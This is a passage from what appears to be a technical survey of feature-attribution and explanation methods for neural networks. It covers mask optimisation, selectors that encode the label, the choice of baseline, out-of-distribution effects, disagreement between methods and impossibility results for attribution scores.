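Several methods combine the two objectives. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that looking for the smallest sufficient set misses other features that also indicate the class, so it adds a term that lowers the class's score on the unselected part of the input. In an image with two roosters, this term favors a mask that covers both. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a region a complete explanation if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller region inside it is both.

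A combined region is useful for finding all the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the pieces of evidence can replace each other. The two roosters can, and the complete explanation includes both birds because one alone is not necessary. In the product of two features, neither feature can replace the other, and the explanation includes both because one alone is not sufficient. Showing the two regions separately would preserve this difference.

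*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) extends the idea from one input to a set of inputs, mainly for tabular data such as credit records. A learned mask selects a few columns, and the method finds a region of values for them. For inputs inside the region, the model's output falls in a certain range with high probability, and for inputs outside it, the output mostly does not. The result is closer to a rule about the model than to an explanation of one prediction.

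### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

A deletion mask can also be small for a less informative reason. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced FIDO, which learns a probability of keeping each pixel. At each step, FIDO draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, so each pixel is either kept or replaced rather than partly blurred. A generative model fills in the replaced pixels with plausible content. The learned probabilities form the heatmap.

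Chang and colleagues tried both deletion and preservation and saw more artefacts in the deletion maps, especially when they filled the gaps with the average colour. They suspect that deletion is too easy because ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, and many meaningless patterns can lower the probability of one class by raising that of any of the other 999. Preservation has to keep the probability of one particular class high, which is harder to do by accident. They therefore used preservation for their remaining experiments.

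Fong and Vedaldi also found such patterns. Without enough smoothing, one deletion mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, which replaced pixels with a constant colour, left the pole in a photograph untouched and made sharp marks in the sky. In both cases the network no longer recognised the object. With hundreds of free mask values, the optimiser can use the borders between original and replaced pixels to draw a pattern, much as an attacker would. The network does respond to the pattern, but the marks in the sky do not explain why it recognised the pole in the unaltered photograph.

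Fong and Vedaldi use the coarse grid, the smoothness penalty and the random shifts to prevent this. To test whether these measures worked, they blurred the finished masks further, converted them to black and white, and used them to replace regions of 5,000 images with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability still fell quickly with all three replacements, which is good evidence that the location of the region mattered rather than some fine detail of the mask.

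However, a smooth mask cannot follow the wires of a fence or a small blood vessel, and Fong and Vedaldi found that their method did poorly on very small objects. In some applications, milder smoothing is enough. *SSplain* (2025), which explains a classifier for an eye disease of premature babies, makes sparsity and smoothness strict constraints on the mask. Sparsity limits the mask to important vessel pixels, and smoothness keeps its segments connected.

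Wagner and colleagues removed the smoothing and instead constrained how the network's neurons respond to the altered image. A neuron's response can be no stronger than its response to the original image, and must have the same sign. If a neuron indicates an edge or a wheel at some position, the mask can weaken that feature or leave it alone, but it should not create one that was absent. They apply the constraint by blocking the gradient through any neuron outside its limits, which leaves the network unchanged.

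As a strict test, they tried to produce explanations for a class that was not in the picture. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs and usually targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Starting from an empty mask, the optimiser could reveal any pixels, with no penalty on their number. Without the constraint, it succeeded for every photograph on all four networks, including one of a lizard, whose masked version was classified as a "limousine" with a probability of 1. With the constraint, it succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on one network and for none on the other three.

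This shows that the constraint prevents masks from creating evidence for an absent class. The result is less conclusive for deletion, which starts from the full image and only has to weaken a class that is present. Wagner and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet50, compared with 0.108 for RISE, where lower is better. But they computed their masks with the deletion objective, which partly optimises for a good score on this test.

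Without smoothing, the method can also give each colour channel of each pixel its own mask value. The preservation masks for school buses were mostly yellow, while those for minivans kept mainly the edges. To test whether the network relied on colour to recognise the buses, Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of photographs that it had classified correctly. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The difference is large, although there were only 42 buses and 21 minivans. A coarse heatmap of the bus would not have revealed this reliance on colour.

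### Masks that encode the answer

Optimising a mask for every image is slow. FIDO, for example, took about a minute per image on one graphics processor. Some methods therefore train a second network, called a selector, that produces a mask for any input in one forward pass. L2X and INVASE train the selector together with a new predictor, which receives only the selected features. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features appear to contain the evidence.

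In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show why this inference fails. They let L2X select a single pixel from each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel does not contain that much information, but the selector had processed the entire image and could signal the digit through the pixel's position, for example by choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor learned this code because the two networks trained together. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes (MNIST has 784 pixels and ten classes), such training with a penalty on the number of selected features has an optimum that selects at most one feature.

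Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on random selections that keep each feature with probability ½. A random selection says nothing about the label, so this predictor can learn only from the values of the features. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to find a small set of features that this predictor can use. The selector has no way to agree on a code with a predictor that learns from random selections. On MNIST, a network that saw every pixel reached 97.8%, and the selections gave these accuracies:

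| Method | With its own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about the accuracy of always guessing the most common digit. The exact figure may be imprecise, because a random selection almost never keeps just one of the 784 pixels, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate. The conclusion does not depend on it, since no single pixel's value could identify 96% of the digits.

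Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the regions each method selected contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

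Jointly trained selectors also tend to omit features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can choose the right image and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already reveals the troponin result. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time.

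*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) still trains a masking network and a classifier jointly. Its objective also includes the classifier's error on unmasked images and a term that encourages similar internal representations for masked and unmasked images. These terms discourage the masking network from encoding the prediction in the mask's shape, but they do not rule it out, because the classifier could still learn to use that shape. An EVAL-X score would help check for this.

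Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. An explanation consists of a selection and the values of the selected features. It encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(label | values, selection) ≠ P(label | values)

Knowing that the method chose these features gives more information about the label than the features' values do. Suppose a method explains pneumonia diagnoses by selecting the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Anyone who knows the method can infer the diagnosis from which feature it selected, although neither height nor hair colour is a symptom. A method that always selects the same features cannot encode the label in its choice, because that choice never varies.

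REAL-X can also encode under this definition. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label, "cat" or "dog". When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant photograph in every image and never the colour. A user would see a dog and the label "dog", with no hint that a different colour would have made the other photograph set the label.

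EVAL-X can miss this. Puli and colleagues prove that explanations with the best possible EVAL-X score do not encode, but a limit on size can make that score unattainable. With one patch, selecting the relevant photograph scored −0.41, while always selecting the same photograph, which cannot encode, scored −0.61. (Higher is better, and a coin toss would score −0.69.) Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the selection, which lowers the first score to −0.87 and leaves the second at −0.61. The low score indicates that the selection omits something, but it does not prove the selected patch irrelevant, because the relevant photograph does contain evidence. The omission is still a problem for any method that looks for the smallest region, since a tight size limit encourages leaving out whatever determined which region to select.

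The same happens when a language model selects the evidence. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it relied on. Each review had one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the closing sentence that determined which one applied.

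## What a feature's absence means

Occlusion, decomposition and learned masks, unlike the plain gradient, all compare the input with a version in which some features are absent, so someone has to decide how to represent an absent feature.

The function Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) shows how much the decision matters. When both features are zero, Mamalakis and colleagues credit the whole output of 1 to X₂. But if b is the baseline for X₂, its contribution is

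cos(0) − cos(b) = 1 − cos(b)

This is 0 if the baseline is 0, 1 if it is π/2 and 2 if it is π. The slopes are 1 and 0 in all three cases. Because the two features do not interact, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same contributions for a given baseline, so switching between these methods would not settle which baseline to use.

Mamalakis and colleagues credit each feature with its own term in the sum and describe this as using a zero baseline. For X₂, this must mean a baseline where the term is zero, such as π/2, because the cosine of zero is 1. Their rule also depends on how the formula is written. The function (sin(X₁) + 5) + (cos(X₂) − 5) is identical to the original, but the terms change from 0 and 1 to 5 and −4. Subtracting each term's value at a baseline removes this dependence because the fives cancel.

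Attribution requires a baseline even for a linear model. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, call attribution without one an ill-defined task. A feature with weight w and value x contributes w · (x − baseline), which equals w · x only if the baseline is zero. In the investment model, the investor's $100,000 and $1,000 contributed $105,000 and $10,000 against a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the average investor, who has $90,000 and $3,000, the contributions are 1.05 · 10,000 = $10,500 and 10 · (−2,000) = −$20,000. The second investment's contribution is now negative and the larger of the two in magnitude.

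### One prediction, four questions

*Carefully choose the baseline* also gives a realistic example. A small network receives a map of one simulated year's temperatures and estimates the planet's temperature with chance variation averaged out. For the 2022 map, it estimated 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction against four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output there | Difference to explain | Regions that mattered most |
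|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Mainly the zone from 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

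With a baseline of zero, the explanation shows why the network estimated a global temperature above freezing, which is mostly because the tropics and subtropics are warm. The 1850–1880 baseline shows which regions made 2022 look warmer than that period, including the Himalayas, which are not important with the zero baseline. Both explanations are correct, but the zero baseline is probably less useful, because no map in the data looked like it and zero means freezing only in Celsius. In kelvins, a baseline of zero would compare 2022 with a planet at absolute zero.

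### Zero by default

Some methods have a built-in baseline. Gradient × input and most LRP rules multiply by the feature's value, so a zero-valued feature always gets a score of zero. Mamalakis and colleagues call such methods "ignorant to zero input".

The researchers demonstrated the problem on a network that judges whether square or circular frames cover more of an image. Pixels in a frame had the value 1 and all others 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frame pixels 0, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. On these shifted images, gradient × input, most LRP rules and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the bodies of the frames a score of zero and mostly marked their outlines.

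These zero scores are correct if the comparison is with an all-zero image. After the shift, that image is filled with the frame colour, so a frame pixel contributes nothing relative to it. Comparing with the empty background is more sensible, and a user can do this with integrated gradients by setting the baseline to −1, the background's new value. The standard versions of gradient × input and LRP have no such setting.

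Users of these methods can instead change what zero means. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that subtracting each feature's mean from the data before training makes the zero baseline the average case. They add that the average may itself be a state that never occurs.

Koenen and Wright sort attribution methods into four groups by the comparison they make. In their artificial data, the feature X₂ adds its own value to the outcome, and its mean is 2. The table gives the scores a perfectly trained network would produce for two values of X₂.

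| Group | Methods | Compared with | Score at X₂ = 2 | Score at X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | No baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input, LRP | Usually zero | 2 | 1 |
| Reference-based, zero baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Zero | 2 | 1 |
| Reference-based, mean baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | The average case | 0 | −1 |
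| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Many cases from the data | 0 | −1 |

At X₂ = 1, the feature adds 1 to the prediction compared with a baseline of zero, but lowers it by 1 compared with the mean. The zero baseline is the right choice for explaining what makes up the predicted number, and the mean is right for explaining why this case differs from others.

Comparing a case with the average case can give a different score from comparing it with many cases and averaging the results. The feature X₃ enters the formula as X₃² and is spread evenly between −1 and 2, so its mean is 0.5. With a mean baseline, X₃ gets a score of zero in a case where X₃ = 0.5. But X₃² averages 1 over the data, so the Shapley-based score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.

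### What each replacement treats as neutral

Users of images and text have more replacements to choose from, and each treats something different as neutral.

| Replacement | Treated as neutral | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Whatever the encoding stores as zero | Dark objects already match it and score too low |
| Mean | The typical value | Real cases may never have this value |
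| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours | Evidence that survives blurring scores too low |
| Noise | A lack of structure | The model may recognise the noise as a texture |
| Samples from the data | The usual variety of values | The samples bring evidence of their own |
| Generative infilling | Whatever fits the surroundings | The generator may put the evidence back |

The mean is an odd choice for yes-or-no features. Koenen and Wright's X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.4, a value no case has. Blur is a poor choice when the model relies on colour. Wagner and colleagues' classifier recognised school buses largely by their yellow, and a blurred school bus is still yellow, so blurring would probably understate the colour's importance.

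Sampling avoids relying on a single replacement. If S is the set of features to keep, Sarpong and Commey write the output without the others as

v(S) = average of f(features in S from x, the others from x′)

where x′ runs over a set of reference inputs, such as examples from the training data. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one example, but the combinations can be strange, such as a rooster's head on a patch of motorway. Generative infilling produces more natural pictures. However, if someone removes one wheel of a car, a good generator will draw another wheel, and the score for the original will be close to zero. This is reasonable if the question is what the wheel adds to the rest of the picture, but not if it is whether the model uses wheels.

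### Floods in radar images

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, measured how much the replacement matters for a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They trained and tested the network on about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods. To explain a prediction, they replaced one patch at a time, usually 32 × 32 pixels. A patch's score was how far the probability of water then fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water, so a positive score means the patch supported the prediction.

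They compared five replacements:

- **The lowest value in the data** gave mostly positive scores to both land and water, and usually higher ones to land. Water looks dark in radar images, so this replacement puts something like a pond on dry land.
- **The average background value** gave scores whose signs depended on the scene. Water counted against the prediction in images that were almost entirely water, but for it in images with somewhat less.
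- **A random constant based on the surrounding pixels** gave similar maps to the background average once the researchers averaged over several draws.
- **A patch from another image** also gave similar maps after averaging, because most of the dataset is land.
- **Shuffling the pixels within the patch** mainly highlighted shorelines, since it keeps the values and destroys their arrangement.

The contradiction was clearest in images with a lot of water, though not in those with the most. In these images, the background average gave positive scores to water and negative scores to land, while shuffling did the reverse. Two users shown different maps of the same image from the same network could therefore draw opposite conclusions.

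Schlegel and Hänsch then deleted patches in the order of their scores on 44 test images. They tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true water, with 1 being a perfect match. With a good map, the score should fall early. With maps made using the lowest value, it stayed close to 0.8 for most of the test, and the area under the curve was typically above 0.7. These maps had ranked land first, although the network depended more on the water. Results with the background average varied by scene, and no replacement was best for every scene. Where the background-average maps ranked water first, the Dice score fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% or 30% of deletions, depending on the type of image. Where they ranked land first, the area under the curve was about 0.6 to 0.7.

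The test also needed a definition of absence. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried replacing regions with random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water, whatever had been there before. They therefore replaced water with the average background and background with the average water.

*Carefully choose the baseline* suggests that classifiers usually need only one baseline, which should contain no information about any class. Such a baseline may not exist for this network, which has to label every pixel as water or background. Any replacement will look more like one or the other.

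### Reacting to the damage

Networks in ordinary use rarely receive photographs with grey squares or sentences with missing words. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they differ from the model's training data. The output may therefore fall because the input is damaged, not because the removed part contained evidence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual form of this objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, the change in input must have caused the change in output because nothing else changed, and that asking how the model would have reacted if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

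Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence. But training does not teach a model how to respond to damaged inputs, so its response depends heavily on the random starting weights and the settings its designers chose. They call explanations based on that response "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people think.

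One example is BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, we replace the word with a special token that stands for a hidden word. The word's score is the model's output for the word minus its output for the token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose the model gives "delightful" a 95% probability of being positive and gives the token 50%. The word then scores 0.45. If another training run gives "delightful" the same 95% but gives the token 90%, the word scores 0.05, even though both models learned the same thing about "delightful".

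The remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs as well. For every text in a batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens, and the choice of replacement for those tokens hardly mattered any more.

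The explanations often scored worse after this training. Hase and colleagues used random search to find a few tokens that preserve the prediction on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping only those tokens raised ordinary models' confidence by 1.5 points but lowered the retrained models' confidence by 15.4 points. They explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find fragments that push an ordinary model to extreme confidence. Some of the apparent success of explanations for ordinary models therefore comes from how those models react to missing tokens.

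The main limitation of retraining is that it produces a different model, whose explanations do not apply to one already in use. It therefore helps only developers who can retrain a model and deploy the new version. Retraining also does not remove the need to define absence. A model that learns to label fragments will tend to give the most common answer for texts containing them, so the definition depends on correlations in the data.

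For models without this training, Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove tokens by measuring how much accuracy the models lost. Accuracy fell least with the special token and with blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens. Replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the special token. Filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though this replacement should look most natural. The researchers take low accuracy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, but this inference is doubtful for infilling because the new words can change the correct label. If a generator turns "a dull film" into "a great film", the text is natural but the original label is wrong.

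### How much disagreement comes from the baseline

The choice of how to represent a feature's absence could explain much of the disagreement between attribution methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods gave different top features, different rankings or opposite signs. Almost all of them thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared. In a separate survey, 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work either relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve it.

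Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause. In their simulations, most contribution methods gave scores that rose and fell together across cases, even when the baselines shifted the scores up or down. Such a shift can change which feature ranks highest in a given case. Other studies of methods that share a baseline support this conclusion. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave almost identical maps for each of the four climate baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore advise using the same baseline for every method in a comparison.

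Plain gradients have no baseline, so baselines cannot explain why they disagree with contribution methods. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

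Higgs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system with three variables. The methods formed three groups: sensitivity, contribution with a built-in baseline, and contribution with a baseline the user chooses. Scores from the sensitivity group and the built-in-baseline group had correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When the researchers ignored the signs, the correlations rose to as much as 0.35, so the groups differed most in the direction of the effects. The two contribution groups differ in more than their baselines, since gradient × input does not average the slope.

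Different targets do not fully explain why attribution methods disagree. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words on average, although their targets differ. For images, the rankings of individual pixels generally differed strongly between gradient-based methods. Noisy gradients may be part of the reason, because a small difference in computation can reorder thousands of pixels with similar scores.

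Koenen and Wright also point out that their simulated data contained no correlated features and no interactions. Interactions can make methods disagree even when the target and the baseline are the same. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion gave x₁ scores of 8/3, 2 and 4 respectively in the two-feature example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

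## Whether one number per feature can state its contribution

Three methods that measure contribution against the same baseline gave different results for ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) because the features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An interaction involves both features, so a method that gives each feature one number has to split the interaction between them, count it twice or leave it out.

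The functions min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₁ · x₂ both rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 is enough to raise the first function to 1, but the second stays at 0 unless both features change.

| Measure | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
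| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Smallest set that keeps the output at 1 | Either feature | Both features |
| Smallest set whose removal takes the output to 0 | Both features | Either feature |

Each attribution of ½ is an average. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal α. The alarm function's slopes are 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, while the product's slopes are α, so the average is ½ in each case. For Shapley values, the first feature added raises the alarm function by 1 and the second adds nothing. With the product, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½ for both functions.

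Each entry correctly answers some question. The alarm's gradient is zero because the alarm is already sounding and a little more smoke changes nothing. Its occlusion scores are zero because it would still sound if either detector alone were removed. Giving each detector half is right in that the two together account for the whole output and have interchangeable roles. The sets show that either detector is enough to sound the alarm and that both must fail to silence it.

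For the safe, raising either feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, which is what the gradient of 1 means. Occlusion gives each key a score of 1 because removing either one closes the safe. These scores add up to 2, twice the output, so they can't serve as shares of it. The halves can, but they don't describe the effect of one key alone, which leaves the safe closed.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give ½ and ½ for (x₁ + x₂)/2, where the features do not interact. Someone who sees only these scores therefore cannot tell whether removing one feature would eliminate none, half or all of the output. Occlusion distinguishes the three functions, with scores of 0, 1 and ½, but it gives the alarm the same zeros as a function that always outputs 1.

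The sets distinguish the alarm from the safe, but they don't show how much each feature contributes. Preserving the full output of x₁ + 0.01 · x₂ requires both features, although the second adds only a hundredth as much as the first. A learned mask with values between 0 and 1 can preserve the alarm's output by keeping either detector fully and deleting the other, or by keeping half of each. These masks all have the same total area, so the usual penalty on area doesn't favor any of them, and the result depends on where the search starts.

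### Adding up scores for a group

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property, sensitivity-n, that makes the conflict precise. It requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output from removing them together. Occlusion satisfies this for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features. For the alarm, n = 1 requires scores of 0 and 0, while n = 2 requires scores that add up to 1. For the safe, n = 1 requires scores of 1 and 1, while n = 2 again requires a sum of 1. No method that assigns one number to each feature can meet both conditions for either function.

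The shortage of numbers gets worse with more features. A model with 20 features has 1,048,575 possible sets of features to remove, and an attribution method has only 20 scores to predict all their effects. The scores can do this only if removing a group always changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing each member alone.

Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. This is true of the methods as a group, but some of them also satisfy it for certain nonlinear models. For x₁² + x₂², which is curved but has no interaction, occlusion and integrated gradients both give x₁² and x₂², which exactly predict the effect of removing either feature or both. Gradient × input gives twice these values, so it fails. Interactions can therefore make all three methods fail, but curvature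 alone can make gradient × input fail.

Since no method can pass for every n on a model with interactions, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's summed scores for random sets of features and the effects of removing those sets. The sets ranged from one feature to about 80% of all features, and they averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs from each dataset. The models classified handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet photographs and film reviews.

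Occlusion best predicted the effect of removing a few features, but in every experiment its correlation with the actual change in output fell steadily as more features were removed. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for larger sets, where the joint effects of features matter more. On Inception V3, the largest network in the comparison, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

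For a shallow network that classified film reviews, one number per word left out very little, even though "not" and "good" ought to interact in a review. The shallow network and a recurrent one both classified 87.3% of reviews correctly. On the shallow network, all the methods gave equivalent scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size. Ancona and colleagues infer that each word contributed to that network's output regardless of context.

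These correlations are a lenient measure, because scores that are all twice as large as they should be still correlate perfectly with the changes in output. The random sets were also scattered over the image, while the parts of an object usually lie next to each other. In the digit experiments, the background had the value −1 and the ink 1, so "removing" a pixel by setting it to zero turned it grey.

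### Scores that are no better than guessing

A contribution score can be useless for some purposes even when features don't interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which computes Shapley values. A method is linear if the score it gives a feature in a sum of models equals the sum of the scores it gives that feature in each model.

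A single feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the model is one of these three:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | When x rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

Every complete method gives x a score of 1 in all three models, because that is the whole difference between the two outputs. Suppose an applicant uses this score to judge whether more income would help. Because the score is the same for the first and third models, the applicant will answer "yes" with the same probability, p, for both. The applicant is then right about the first model with probability p and about the third with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the applicant ignored the score and tossed a coin, fair or biased.

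The theorem shows that the rate of correct "yes" answers plus the rate of correct "no" answers cannot exceed 1 when each rate is taken for its worst model. In this sense, the scores are no better than guessing. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since the other features can enter as separate terms.

The model class also has to be moderately rich, so that a model can behave one way near the input and be adjusted elsewhere to keep the score the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. If the applicant knew the model was linear, a score of 1 would imply a slope of 1. The construction also needs some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user asks about.

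The results cover three kinds of task: describing how the model behaves near an input, finding what someone could change to get a different decision, and identifying spurious features, which the model should not rely on. The last is difficult because a feature can get a large score even when the output does not respond to it near the input, as the second row of the table shows.

Plain gradients are not complete, so this argument doesn't apply to them. In the example they are 1, 0 and −1, which identifies the three models correctly. But they have a similar weakness over larger changes. If a model has a slope of 1 at the input but turns downwards at x = 1.01, the gradient gives the wrong answer about raising x by 0.2. The gradient is reliable only if the slope keeps its sign over the range the user cares about.

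*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods. For example, the applicant could run the model at incomes of 1.05, 1.1, 1.15 and 1.2. One feature takes only a few runs, but the number of combinations grows quickly if several features may change together.

Completeness and linearity are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both. The theorem also doesn't imply that methods must disagree, since all complete methods agree on the three models above and are equally unhelpful to the applicant. Sarpong and Commey therefore misdescribe the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem is a worst-case result, and it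 leaves open how often the scores mislead people about networks trained in practice.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that explanations of single predictions provide no tangible information about a complex model unless its developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This seems too strong for contribution scores. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 is how far the output would fall if the feature went to its baseline, though it doesn't show what would happen if the feature moved to any other value.

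### Letting the task choose

If each measure accurately describes something different, one reasonable response is to choose among them according to the task rather than look for a single best one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) formalise this pluralist view in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showing that eight methods all fit a linear model to the network's behaviour but differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the fit.

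| Methods | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Slopes |
| C-LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
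| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | The input with some features set to zero, weighted differently by each method | Outputs |

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood of altered inputs, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network and the closest linear model.

The alarm and the safe illustrate this. Consider the four inputs in which each feature is either 0 or 1, and compute

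f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This is 0 for any linear formula, but −1 for the alarm and 1 for the safe. The errors at the four inputs must account for the difference of 1, so at least one of them must be ¼ or more. The linear formulas with a largest error of ¼ are ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼ for the alarm and ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼ for the safe. Even these best fits have the same weights and differ only in the constant, which attribution maps don't show.

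The theorem is less of a practical obstacle than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. The experiments are more useful. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 health, economic and demographic features. For 100 test cases, they altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they set the features to zero, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The best methods for a user therefore depended on which kind of change the user had in mind.

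Han and colleagues also propose, as general guidance for choosing a method, that an explanation of a linear network should recover the network exactly. By this standard they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data. The standard forms of the contribution methods fail on continuous data because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, rather than the weight alone.

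This principle has a preference for sensitivity built in. In the investment model, the sensitivities 1.05 and 10 would satisfy it and the contributions $105,000 and $10,000 would not, although the contributions correctly show where the capital came from. Their example of a periodic function is a better argument against relying on removal for continuous features. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion gives x a score of zero at x = 1, although the slope there is −π.

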